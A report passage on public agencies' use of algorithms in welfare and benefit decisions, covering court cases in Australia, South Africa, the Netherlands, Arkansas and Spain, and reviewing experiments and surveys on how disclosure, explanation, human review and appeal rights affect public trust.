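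Twala's order on the checks went further than it needed to. The applicants had proposed, as an alternative, that SASSA disregard the bank check only until it had fixed specific faults. Twala accepted that the state needs safeguards against fraud but struck down the two main ones altogether. The state's lawyers warned that payments would stop while SASSA redesigned the system. A crude check does less harm if the people it wrongly excludes can explain themselves to someone, so an appeal court could, without contradiction, restore some of the checks and keep the right to submit evidence.

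The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that judges asked whether the online system shuts out people without phones or digital skills, and whether kiosks at SASSA offices are enough. The government put the cost of the High Court's order at up to R139 billion a year. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that on 25 November the court had still not ruled and the department was holding back its policy for a permanent replacement. An appeal normally suspends a court's order in South Africa, so Twala's ruling has so far changed little for the roughly eight million people who receive the grant or for those SASSA refuses.

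### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked some claims afterwards. From 2013 a model scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. Pi and colleagues note that the system treated dual and foreign nationality as risk factors. The officials saw the score but not the reasons for it.

Although the model selected whom to check, people caused much of the damage. Officials and courts read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit for a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the childcare bill. Many families received demands for tens of thousands of euros with little explanation of what they had done wrong. Some who asked for their files got pages with most of the text blacked out.

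Parents could seek human review, first by objecting to the tax authority and then by going to court, and many did. But the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, and has since acknowledged that it did so for too long. Under that reading, a more attentive reviewer would have reached the same result for a parent who had made a small mistake. This is evidence against blaming the affair simply on a lack of human review.

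The national ombudsman and a lawyer inside the tax authority both gave warnings in 2017, but the lawyer's superiors set her memo aside. A lawyer for some of the parents, two persistent members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws brought the affair to wider attention. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called it an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority for its use of nationality. The government promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each, but working out their full losses has taken years.

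### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled people at home through Medicaid, its public health programme for people on low incomes. Until 2016, nurses assessed each person and used their own judgment to recommend a number of hours of care. After that, a nurse entered the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and an algorithm used some of the answers to place the person in one of about twenty groups, each with a fixed allowance of hours. Nearly half of recipients had their hours cut substantially.

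People learned their new hours but not how the state had worked them out. The nurse who visited them at home could see that they needed more help, but she could not change the result. They could ask for a hearing, but it was hard to prepare without knowing which answers had affected the result. In 2016 a federal court found that the state's notices did not explain the cuts adequately.

Litigation by Legal Aid of Arkansas revealed that the software had handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which had reduced the care hours of hundreds of people. No recipient could have discovered this from her own file, because her answers were correct and the error was in how the software processed them. A state court struck down the rule in 2018 because the agency had not properly consulted the public before adopting it, and Arkansas replaced the system. Danielle Citron's argument that software makes rules without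 consultation therefore succeeded in court, but by then people had lived for more than two years with too little help with washing and eating.

### Spain's BOSCO ruling

BOSCO is a program that decides whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. People apply through their electricity company, which submits their details and receives an answer. Refused applicants learned little about the reasons.

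Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, built an online tool to help people work out whether they qualified for a discount on their electricity bills. Its staff noticed that BOSCO, the government program that checks eligibility, was refusing some people who qualified, including certain people on widow's pensions. In 2018 Civio asked the government for the program's source code. The transparency council granted access to the technical specification and test results but not to the code, and two courts then sided with the government, which cited intellectual property and security.

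In September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that Civio was entitled to the code. It held that the public's right to information carries particular weight when software determines people's social rights, and that the government's copyright didn't outweigh that right. The judges also reasoned that outside scrutiny can help people find security weaknesses as well as exploit them. The UK government takes a similar view of secrecy as a security measure in its guidance on algorithmic records.

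The wait for the document lasted seven years, and the judgment concerned only access, so it didn't reopen any refused applications. Civio could use the code because it already understood the eligibility rules and had a list of suspicious refusals to test. Source code would reveal much less about a language model, so the comparable disclosure would be permission to run test cases through the system.

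### Denial, delay and narrower routes

Pi and colleagues sort the ways that institutions respond to a challenge into six kinds. Several of them appear in these cases:

- **Playing down the harm.** Arkansas officials pointed to recipients whose hours had risen. They also defended the algorithm as "much more objective" than nurses.
- **Narrowing the route.** Arkansas argued that patients had to exhaust the agency's own procedures before they went to court, and the state's supreme court disagreed. South Africa wrote its limits on appeal evidence into the regulations.
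- **Secrecy.** Idaho called the formula for its Medicaid care budgets a trade secret, much as Spain relied on copyright.
- **Concession and delay.** Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted changing the system. Australia did something similar when it cancelled Masterton's debt.

Settling claims one at a time looks generous, and it can be the most effective of these tactics because the person with the strongest case drops the challenge while the rule stays in force.

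When Idaho withheld its formula, the plaintiffs argued instead that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. They won a court-ordered replacement in 2017, but the state still hadn't fully introduced it when Pi and colleagues wrote about the case, fourteen years into the dispute.

Four of the 43 disputes ended within the year they began, including the one over the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020. Pi and colleagues explain that in each case the harm was immediate, somebody was clearly responsible, and the institution could switch to an alternative with little loss. Robodebt fits this only in part. By 2017 it was clear what the harm was and who was responsible, and the agency could have gone back to checking earnings with employers. But the government had presented the scheme as a budget saving, so correcting the errors meant giving up money it was counting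 on. South Africa's Treasury openly made a similar argument. This supports the researchers' point that institutions weigh what they would lose by giving way. But 43 deliberately chosen cases cannot establish their stronger claim, that no amount of one favourable factor can make up for the lack of another.

### Whether an override rate would have helped

These cases do not show that an annual override rate would have revealed the problems sooner, and in most of them nobody could override a decision.

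| Case | What the system did | Who could change its output before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaged a year's income | Often nobody |
| South African grant | Matched bank and database records | Nobody |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Scored applications for checking | The official who examined the file |
| Arkansas home care | Converted answers into hours | Nobody, though a nurse entered the answers |
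| BOSCO | Applied eligibility rules to official records | Nobody |

An agency that had to publish an override rate of zero, or explain why it had no rate, might have faced an awkward question about whether its staff could overrule the software. That would have been useful in Arkansas. In the Netherlands, the rate would have counted the flagged parents whom officials cleared, but it would not have shown that the repayment demands were far too harsh. In Australia, the public criticism of 2016 was already a much stronger warning than any annual table of override rates would have been.

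A random check of refusals would have been more informative. SASSA could have re-examined 400 randomly chosen refusals in South Africa and let each person explain their deposits, which would have been very little work compared with a million appeals a month. If one refusal in three was wrong, SASSA could have estimated that share to within about 5 percentage points.

### Trust afterwards

Pi and colleagues recorded who challenged each system, how the institution responded and what changed, but not whether public trust in the institution fell. Changes in national polls are hard to attribute to a single scandal. The Dutch national statistics office found that trust in the lower house of parliament fell sharply between 2020 and 2023. The childcare affair brought down the cabinet early in that period. But trust had been unusually high in the first year of the pandemic, and the parties then took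 most of 2021 to form a new government, so nobody can say how much of the fall the affair caused.

If the affair did lower trust, that was not necessarily a further harm by Onora O'Neill's standard, because the Dutch parents had excellent reasons to withdraw their trust. South Africa's director of appeals told The Citizen that most appellants "now realise that even appealing may not yield positive results". On the published figures, their expectations of the tribunal were correct.

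## Experiments on disclosure, human review and trust

Experiments are better than national polls at isolating what changes trust. Researchers randomly choose which participants are told that a decision involved AI, that a human checked it or that there is a right to appeal, and then compare the groups' answers. The drawback is a lack of realism, since participants usually read a short invented story and have no benefit or visa of their own at stake.

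### Admitting to the use of AI

In 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, published 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In all of them, participants placed less trust in people who disclosed using AI. Ober (2025) reports three of the results in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less when they learned that he used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less.

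None of these scenarios involves a government agency. The journal's summary, *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)* (OBHDP, 2025), lists supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, creatives and investment funds. The professor comes closest to an official like Paul Teague, because students seldom choose who grades them and the grade can affect their future. The graphic designer is a poor match because her clients pay for her own skill and may feel cheated if software did the work, whereas people who apply for a disability benefit aren't seeking an official's writing skill.

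A follow-up experiment used a document more like Denise Harlow's refusal. Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them the managing director's letter dismissing a colleague. A randomly chosen group learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the rest saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 among those told about ChatGPT and 2.81 among the rest, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. Because the sample was small, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.05 to 0.87, so the true effect could be trivial or large. A replication found the same pattern.

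Everybody read the same letter, so the penalty for disclosing AI use can't reflect worse writing. Schilke and Reimann argue that people see using AI as a departure from how such work is normally done, and therefore doubt the user's commitment and sincerity. Participants' ratings fit that explanation, but the experiment randomised only the disclosure, so it doesn't establish which judgement came first. If the explanation is right, the penalty should shrink as AI becomes an ordinary part of office work.

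In written interviews for the same project, one person complained that a hiring manager who used ChatGPT was "outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology". Denise could fairly have said this of Teague. Disclosure can be evidence that nobody read the file, so lower trust after disclosure isn't always prejudice against machines.

Gentler wording didn't remove the trust penalty. According to Ober, trust still fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. OBHDP reports that the penalty also appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. These results give no reason to expect that readers would forgive an agency because the law required the notice.

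An agency that discloses its use of AI must also decide how much detail to give. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) study this question for news articles. They note that researchers know little about how the level of detail affects readers' trust.

### Exposure by somebody else

Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when a third party revealed someone's AI use than when the person admitted it. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), they conclude that being upfront may be the better policy, even though it lowers trust.

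The two findings are compatible because they use different comparisons. Disclosure lowers trust relative to a silence that nobody ever breaks. Exposure lowers it more, presumably because it reveals both the AI use and the attempt to hide it. Let *d* be the trust an agency loses by disclosing, *x* the trust it loses if somebody exposes it, and *p* the probability of exposure. Silence costs *px* on average, so disclosure preserves more trust if

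*p* > *d*/*x*

If exposure did twice as much damage as disclosure, an agency would be better off disclosing whenever the chance of exposure was above 50 per cent. If it did four times as much, the threshold would be 25 per cent.

A government agency probably runs a higher risk of exposure than a graphic designer. It uses the same tool on thousands of cases, and a court may order it to explain itself. The public can also request its records, which is how campaigners learned about the Home Office's IPIC tool. One newspaper report can reach everybody at once, including claimants whose cases were decided correctly. But the formula covers only trust. Denise needed to see the summary to correct it, which is a reason to disclose it even if nobody would otherwise have found out.

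Research on other kinds of bad news also supports disclosure. In three experiments reported in *Softening the Blow*, Fennis and Stroebe (2013) found that people trusted a company more, and were more willing to choose it, when it disclosed a negative event itself than when a third party did. *Online Appendix for The Damaging Effect of Leaks* describes a Swiss experiment that made a similar comparison using fictional federal ministers. Neither study concerned AI, so the case for disclosure by agencies combines evidence about AI in private work with evidence about other bad news.

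### Explanations and access to the algorithm

At a minimum, an agency can tell people that it used AI. It can also open the algorithm to inspection or explain how the algorithm reached a particular decision. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested both with two invented government decisions: a refused visa, where officials had little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they had more.

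Explanation raised trust more than access did. Some of the added trust extended from the algorithm to the human official, which suggests that a good explanation can increase trust in an agency as well as in its software. But the effects were not consistent across the two decisions. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a database of replications, describes how Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025. Explanation raised trust again, but this time access also had an effect.

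An algorithm register mainly provides access. Denise's adviser can learn from the register that the agency uses a summariser and who is responsible for it, but not why the agency refused Denise. If Grimmelikhuijsen's result holds, a clear letter would do more than a register to build trust among people who receive decisions.

The best British evidence also suggests that access has a small effect. *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a *conjoint experiment* with 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. In a conjoint experiment, participants choose between two options whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate the influence of each feature separately. The options here were AI systems for processing permits. Everyone compared five pairs of systems for work visas, then five pairs for residents' parking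 permits. For the parking permits, half the sample read that officials had little discretion and half read that they had a lot.

The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often people chose a system.

| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, wide discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Algorithm 90% accurate instead of 80% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
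| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Details of the algorithm withheld | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Humans contribute 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Withholding a system's details, rather than making them available on request, made people only slightly less likely to choose it. Offering details on request is weaker disclosure than publishing them, and participants never saw the details. A real register entry might reassure some readers and alarm others, depending on what the agency wrote in it.

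Explanations may raise trust regardless of their content. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* describes two representative survey experiments, with 717 and 1,005 participants, using a mock version of a system the Dutch police use. In the first experiment, explaining the procedure, the rationale or both raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. This helps when the recommendations are sound, but if nearly any explanation has this effect, a plausible one could also lead people to follow a bad recommendation.

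Agencies probably shouldn't spend much effort looking for the perfect style of explanation. In three experiments reported in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) found that style affected people's sense of justice mainly when they saw several styles. When they saw one style repeatedly, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect of the explanation. A claimant normally receives one letter and has nothing to compare it with. The conjoint experiment calls for the same caution, because its table drew attention to features that many people would never look up. Horvath and colleagues acknowledge that citizens may neither have nor seek such complete information.

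### Saying that a human is involved

Agencies often answer worries about AI by saying that a human takes part in every decision. In a Japanese experiment on nursing-care plans, published in 2021, Naomi Aoki found that this kind of assurance increased trust in the use of AI. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* reports three studies in which British respondents also preferred AI to advise human decision-makers rather than decide by itself.

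People don't seem to give human involvement much weight when they also have other features to consider. In the conjoint experiment, a human share of 75 per cent made people 4 points more likely to choose a visa system, less than a quarter of the effect of high accuracy. For parking permits where officials had little discretion, the gain was 3 points, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Where officials had wide discretion over parking permits, people showed no clear preference for a large human share, perhaps because they feared favouritism.

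The experiment may understate the value of human involvement, because even the most automated option said that "an administrator processes the application", with the algorithm making 100 per cent of the decision. Some participants might have found a system with no administrator much less acceptable. For visas, a larger human share of the decision appealed to people who generally preferred dealing with officials in person, but made little difference to people who preferred apps.

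Participants disliked systems that were inaccurate or allowed no appeal about as much when humans contributed most of the decision as when they contributed none. An agency therefore shouldn't expect people to accept a poor system just because an official takes part in the decision.

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) found no effect of human oversight on perceived fairness in an experiment on bank loans. The researchers recruited 279 people online, told them that a bank had rejected a loan application from somebody called Kim, and analysed the answers of the 267 who passed attention checks. They randomly varied whether Kim received an explanation, whether a human expert oversaw the algorithm, whether Kim could contest the decision, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

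Oversight made no difference to how fair participants thought the procedure was, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence that there was no effect. But the researchers had chosen the sample size to detect moderate effects, so they could easily have missed one as small as Horvath and colleagues found. Exploratory results suggested that a human overseer made the process seem slightly less consistent and more open to bias. When asked what would have made the process fairer, however, 75 of the 267 wanted more human involvement. Others liked the speed of a decision without humans.

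Earlier research is mixed too. According to Yurrita and colleagues, Nagtegaal found that public employees could see management decisions as fairer when humans and algorithms made them together. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that people considered such shared decisions fairer than fully automated ones.

These studies mention the human overseer only briefly in a written scenario. Participants didn't learn whether the expert had time to read Kim's application or had ever corrected the algorithm. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* discusses whether human oversight reduces the risks of AI or merely induces unwarranted trust. In the food-stamp experiment, caseworkers often accepted wrong suggestions. An agency could therefore truthfully say that an official approves every decision, and people could trust it more as a result, even if most of the errors got through.

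A more useful assurance might describe the official. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) examine how the make-up of the human decision-maker affects people's sense of fairness, and consider ability, benevolence and integrity separately. Those qualities are closer to what Denise would want to know about Teague than the fact that he is human.

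### Offering an appeal

Offering an appeal has a larger and more consistent effect than an assurance about human involvement. In the conjoint experiment, a system lost between 9 and 12 points when the appeal was removed, and the loss was at least as large for parking permits as for visas. Many participants might need a parking permit, while few would ever apply for a British work visa.

In the loan experiment, being able to contest the decision also made the procedure seem fairer, and accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in those ratings that the other factors did not explain. Explanations improved participants' ratings of whether the bank had given Kim adequate information, and accounted for about 22 per cent of the remaining variation there. Participants' views of the procedure predicted their overall sense of fairness more strongly than their views of the information did.

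Participants thought the bank was fairer when Kim could contest the decision, but they still thought Kim had little say in the process. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's say at −1.84 without a right to contest the decision, and at −0.81 or −0.65 with one of the two kinds of challenge. Some appeals may help even less, since Vaccaro and colleagues had earlier tested several designs and found that none improved perceived fairness.

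The right to contest improved the ratings just as much when Kim had no explanation to base a challenge on. Participants evidently gave the bank credit for the right without asking whether Kim could use it. In the legal disputes that Stewart collected, only one in eleven challengers without evidence won. Denise's refusal also came with instructions for requesting a review, but that review repeated the mistake.

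People may want a human reviewer for reasons beyond accuracy. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, propose that people want control over the process to improve their chances of a favourable result, and expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm. Their online study supports this, finding that people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Interaction with the reviewer mattered because it allowed influence and ensured understanding.

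If a reviewer listened to Denise, she would influence them by helping them understand how far she can walk. But a persuasive claimant with a weak claim could talk the reviewer into an error. A preference for human review is therefore poor evidence that human reviewers decide more accurately, though it is a good reason to let claimants speak to them.

### Showing people how often the system is wrong

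In the conjoint experiment, accuracy had a larger effect than human involvement or the option to appeal, except for parking permits with wide discretion, where removing the option to appeal mattered slightly more. Every system came with an accuracy figure, so the results show that people respond to such a figure, but not whether publishing one builds more trust than publishing none. A published figure of 94 per cent may please people who had assumed 80 per cent but disappoint those who had assumed 99.

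The percentages also applied only to the algorithm. Participants saw no estimate of how many decisions were still wrong after an official had checked them, which is what a claimant would most want to know.

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, also tested how errors affect whether people consider a decision legitimate. They used short scenarios about public policy decisions and varied the errors in the outcomes, the type of decision, the input data and the procedures for governing the system. Reading about an error in a scenario is different from seeing an annual figure on an agency's website.

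*Transparency and Trust in Government* sets out two rival predictions about government performance figures in general. Optimists expect people to trust a government more when they can see its results against clear targets. Pessimists reply that policy is too complicated to communicate easily in this way. Figures on AI also seem likely to be hard to communicate, because an override rate easily misleads even careful readers.

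No participant in these experiments saw an entry from an algorithm register, an override rate or an overturn rate. This is the central gap in the evidence on trust, because two of the three reforms governments are being urged to adopt consist of publishing these things. Predictions that publishing them would raise or lower trust rest on analogies with other kinds of disclosure.

Britain's Government Digital Service, which runs the algorithmic transparency standard, lists among its achievements for March 2026 that it evaluated how the published records affect public trust. It says on its progress page that the work "provided insights" but gives no results, and it describes the method as an analysis of published records. Such an analysis can show whether the records are clear and complete, but to learn whether they change trust, researchers would have to compare people who read them with people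 who don't.

Researchers could cheaply test how the choice of overturn rate affects trust. They could tell one group that tribunals overturned 65 per cent of the disability benefit decisions they heard, and another that tribunals overturned 3 per cent of all initial decisions. Both figures are true and describe the same benefit over the same years. If trust differed sharply between the groups, ministers and newspapers would have a strong incentive to choose whichever figure suited them, and a publication rule would need to require both.

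Researchers studying override rates would also have to ask people what they thought the figure meant, because one reader might take a rate of 5 per cent as a sign of vigilant officials and another as a sign of a faulty AI.

### Whose trustworthiness people judged

Somebody can distrust a decision and still trust the agency that made it. Denise might have trusted her agency more for admitting that it used a summariser, but trusted the refusal less because it was based on the summary. A single question about trust would combine the two and might show no change. The experiments mostly measure trust in something narrower than an agency.

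| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Schilke and Reimann | Disclosure of AI use | The person who used it |
| Grimmelikhuijsen | Access and explanation | The algorithm and the official |
| Horvath and colleagues | Features of a permit system | Which system they preferred, and how fair each was |
| Yurrita and colleagues | Explanation, oversight and a right to contest | The fairness of a bank's decision process |

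None of these experiments measured trust in government as a whole. People might think better of one visa system without changing their view of the Home Office, let alone of government. The experiments also did not follow people over time. Somebody who has just read about an appeal process might rate it highly, then change her mind after waiting 37 weeks for a hearing.

These experiments also measure attitudes more than actions. Disclosure might make claimants slightly more suspicious, leading more of them to check the facts the agency had used and find errors. In an experiment that measured only trust, this would look like a failure.

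Even an accurate measure of average trust would not show whether people trusted the right agencies. In this invented example, participants rate their trust from 1 to 7, and two agencies either disclose nothing or publish their error rates.

| | Stays silent | Publishes its error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate agency | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Inaccurate agency | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Average | 5.0 | 4.8 |

People who saw no figures trusted both agencies equally, while those who saw them trusted the accurate agency 1.2 points more. Publication therefore met O'Neill's standard of intelligently placed trust, although it lowered average trust by 0.2 points. A simple comparison of averages would suggest that publication does harm, so to detect the benefit, researchers have to vary the quality of the system as well as what people learn about it.

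The conjoint experiment suggests that people can make this distinction when they see the accuracy of two systems side by side. They couldn't make it from an override rate alone, since a careful office and a careless one can report the same rate.

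## What surveys and public deliberation say people want

*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that only 18 per cent of people in Britain had heard of using AI to decide who qualifies for a welfare benefit. Many answers about government AI are therefore first reactions and depend a good deal on how the question is worded.

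### Wishes and expectations

The Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents between 25 October and 24 November 2024. It asked what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with AI, and let them choose as many answers as they liked. The most common answer was laws and regulation, chosen by 72 per cent, followed by procedures for appealing against AI decisions, chosen by 65 per cent.

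That question covered AI anywhere, including in banks and hospitals. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, asked about AI in government in its 2025 trust survey. It told people to think about how agencies could use AI in the future, then asked "how confident are you that they will achieve the following outcomes?" The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) counts anyone who answered 6 or more on a 0-to-10 scale as confident.

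| Safeguard | What people want (UK, 2024) | What people are confident government will do (OECD average, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 61% would be more comfortable if they had information on how AI made decisions about them | 34% expect agencies to be transparent about their use of AI |
| Human involvement | 37% say humans should always decide and be able to explain (a separate question) | 37% expect humans to keep the final decision in critical areas |
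| Appeal | 65% would be more comfortable with a way to appeal | Not asked |

The columns measure different things in different populations, so the difference between them isn't meaningful. Someone who badly wants transparency may still doubt that the government will provide it, so a low figure in the last column doesn't show that people are indifferent to a safeguard. People were more confident that AI would bring better-tailored services (43 per cent) and lower costs (42 per cent) than that it would treat everyone fairly (35 per cent). About a third weren't confident of any of the six outcomes.

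In February 2026, 67 per cent of US adults had little or no confidence in their government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively", up from 62 per cent in August 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2026). These figures are also easy to misread as views on the government's own use of AI. The 5,119 respondents were asked about regulating other people's AI, not about a benefits office that uses its own.

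Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reports on a British poll of more than 2,000 adults, published in December 2025. It found that 40 per cent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, while 41 per cent thought that AI was dangerous and that the public sector shouldn't use it.

### Explanations, accuracy and officials

The Ada Lovelace Institute also asked people to weigh explanations against accuracy. It told them that AI systems often aim to be faster and more accurate than humans, but that a particular decision may be impossible to explain. Sixty-two per cent said a decision should always come with an explanation. That figure apparently includes the 37 per cent who wanted humans to make every decision. Only 8 per cent put accuracy first.

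In the conjoint experiment on visas and parking permits, by contrast, accuracy usually mattered most and details of the algorithm mattered little. The two results may be compatible, because those details were about the system as a whole, while the survey question was about explanations of particular decisions. The question also didn't specify how much accuracy people would have to give up for explanations. Some of the 62 per cent might change their minds if explanations meant one wrong decision in five instead of one in a hundred.

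Support for human involvement is harder to interpret. When the survey listed possible concerns about using AI to assess benefit claims, 60 per cent chose the risk that staff would rely on the technology over their own professional judgment. Having an official sign every decision doesn't remove that worry, because the official could still defer to the technology. People could choose several concerns, and 60 per cent also chose the risk that the technology would fail to account for individual differences. Fifty-two per cent expected AI to be faster than welfare officers, and 23 per cent expected it to be more accurate.

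### Differences between decisions and between people

People judge each use of AI separately. In the same survey, 86 per cent thought AI would be beneficial for assessing cancer risk from a scan, but only 47 per cent thought so for benefit claims. Concern about using AI to assess benefit claims rose from 44 per cent in the 2022/23 survey to 59 per cent. Changes in the sample, which the institute warns about, could explain part of that rise.

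People want safeguards even where they expect AI to help. *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), a tracker survey by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), found that 52 per cent of 4,947 adults surveyed online in July and August 2024 expected AI to improve healthcare. Healthcare was also the area they most often put among the top three that governments should "carefully manage" to prevent bad outcomes. DSIT also telephoned 200 people who make very little use of digital technology, and about nine in ten of them worried that "important decisions will be made by computers without human input". They were far more worried than the online sample about several other risks too, although people may answer differently on the telephone.

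These are some of the people whom an online-only service would serve worst. Others who are more exposed to government decisions are also more wary:

- **Low incomes.** In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 68 per cent of people on low incomes were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, compared with 63 per cent of everyone.
- **Ethnicity.** Seventy-one per cent of Black respondents were concerned about AI in benefit assessments, compared with 59 per cent overall. There were only 198 Black respondents, so the margin of error is at least 6 points.
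- **Discrimination.** Across OECD countries, 40 per cent of people who feel they may face discrimination had no confidence in any of the six outcomes.

Income itself seems to affect how people see AI. People on low incomes still saw less net benefit in most uses of AI after the Ada Lovelace Institute adjusted for education, digital skills, ethnicity and other factors. The same adjustment left no statistically significant difference for Black respondents. Asian respondents were more positive than others about most uses.

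The surveys probably miss many of the people who matter most here. *License to build* (Parker, 2025) notes that research can leave out heavy users of public services, many of them vulnerable. Surveys also can't easily identify people who have received an AI-assisted decision, because people like Denise Harlow don't know they received one.

The Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services* (2025) reports a much larger survey, with more than 15,000 responses from July 2024 to June 2025. It covers people who had recently used public services, and its main results concern services in general, not AI. Trust rose by four points to 62 per cent. People were least satisfied with their chances to give feedback and with parts of the process, such as progress updates and clarity about how the service makes decisions. Satisfaction was 83 per cent among people who applied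 for a passport but 58 per cent among people who applied for a payment from Centrelink, the welfare service at the centre of Robodebt. Outcomes may explain much of that gap, since nearly everybody who applies for a passport gets one.

When people said their trust had risen, they most often credited shorter waits, better digital services, clearer communication and helpful staff. An agency might therefore gain more trust by answering letters sooner than by publishing more information about its software. These answers are weak evidence about what an algorithm register could do, however, because people can't credit a register they have never heard of.

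### Four weeks of deliberation

For *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), the research firm BritainThinks studied what people think public agencies should disclose about algorithms. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, commissioned the work. BritainThinks recruited 36 people of varied ages and backgrounds, half of them with low trust in institutions, and 32 completed the study. Over four weeks, they did written tasks online and met by video in groups of six, which gave them much longer to think than the seconds survey respondents have for each question.

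Each participant began with one of three cases. In the first, a public employer used an algorithm to score video interviews and choose whom to invite to the next stage. In the second, a police force used crime records to decide where to send officers. In the third, a car park's cameras read number plates and alerted a warden if a driver hadn't paid. Participants then ranked nine categories of information, and in the last phase they designed notices and web pages for the three cases.

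Hardly any participants had known that public bodies used algorithms. Once they knew, most maintained that every category of information should be available somewhere. They thought an agency that withheld some of it couldn't claim to be transparent. They also thought the detail would be useful if something went wrong. One participant wanted it available "so you can see if you have the right to complain or not".

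Participants didn't expect to read the information otherwise. When BritainThinks asked halfway through what mattered most, 12 of the 32 chose simple information for citizens about decisions that affect them directly, and only 3 chose detailed information for experts, journalists and charities. Some changed their minds when they had to design the pages and realised how little of the material they would look at. They came to think it more important for experts to have the detail, and expected those experts to raise the alarm on everyone else's behalf. One participant said that without independent scrutiny, "an untrained eye will just assume it's right".

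How participants wanted to be told about an algorithm depended on how likely it was to go wrong and how much harm that would do. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the parking system an average trust score of 7.5, the policing system 4.7 and the recruitment system 3.9. For parking, they thought a sign at the entrance was enough, with a code to scan for more information. For recruitment, they wanted the employer to tell candidates before they applied and again when it sent the result. Knowing the criteria would help candidates prepare and make sense of a rejection. None of the cases involved a welfare benefit, but a claim like Denise's is more like the job application than the parking case. By the participants' reasoning, her agency should have mentioned the summariser on the claim form and again in the refusal letter.

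The study also bears on whether agencies should name an accountable official. In the ranking exercise, "who is responsible for the algorithm?" came seventh of nine. A way to ask questions or raise concerns came sixth, but it became one of the most important items in the group discussions. Some participants cared less about who was in charge than about getting an answer. A name and a working telephone number would satisfy both wishes, but if an agency provides only one, these participants would mostly want the number.

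Participants reacted differently to information about risks. One man who was initially sceptical of the policing system raised his trust score from 4 to 7 as he learned more. A woman considering the same case lowered hers from 7 to 5, partly because the list of risks alarmed her. A group of 32 is too small to show which reaction is more common.

### The two tiers of the British record

The UK government's ATRS template followed later in 2021 and has two tiers, much like the participants' design. Tier one is a short summary for general readers, with a contact address. Tier two contains the detail specialists would want.

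Participants wanted the first tier to reach the people affected through a sign, a letter or a leaflet, and only the second to be left to a website. The standard instead puts both tiers on a website, and departments don't have to tell a claimant that a record exists. BritainThinks had warned that information people must look for was unlikely to have much effect on public knowledge or trust, because few would know to look for it.

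### Safeguards without a price

People approve of nearly every safeguard listed in a survey, partly because they don't have to give anything up for it. Respondents to the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, for example, could choose laws, appeals and information together. Researchers would learn more by asking whether people would wait an extra three weeks for a benefit so that an official could read the whole file, or accept fewer telephone staff so that the agency could hire reviewers. Some would surely say yes, but probably fewer than chose the safeguards when there was no trade-off.

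People also value safeguards they may never use. Far more respondents said an appeal procedure would make them comfortable than ever appeal against a decision. A register can be worth having for the same reason, but it is much less useful if the people who need it can't find it.

Opinion research can't show how many people open a register, and participants' own predictions are a poor guide. In the BritainThinks study, participants as a group expected to look only if they had a problem. But at the end of the study, two of the participants profiled rated their likelihood of looking up more information at 5 out of 5. They had just spent four weeks discussing algorithms, which most claimants will never do.

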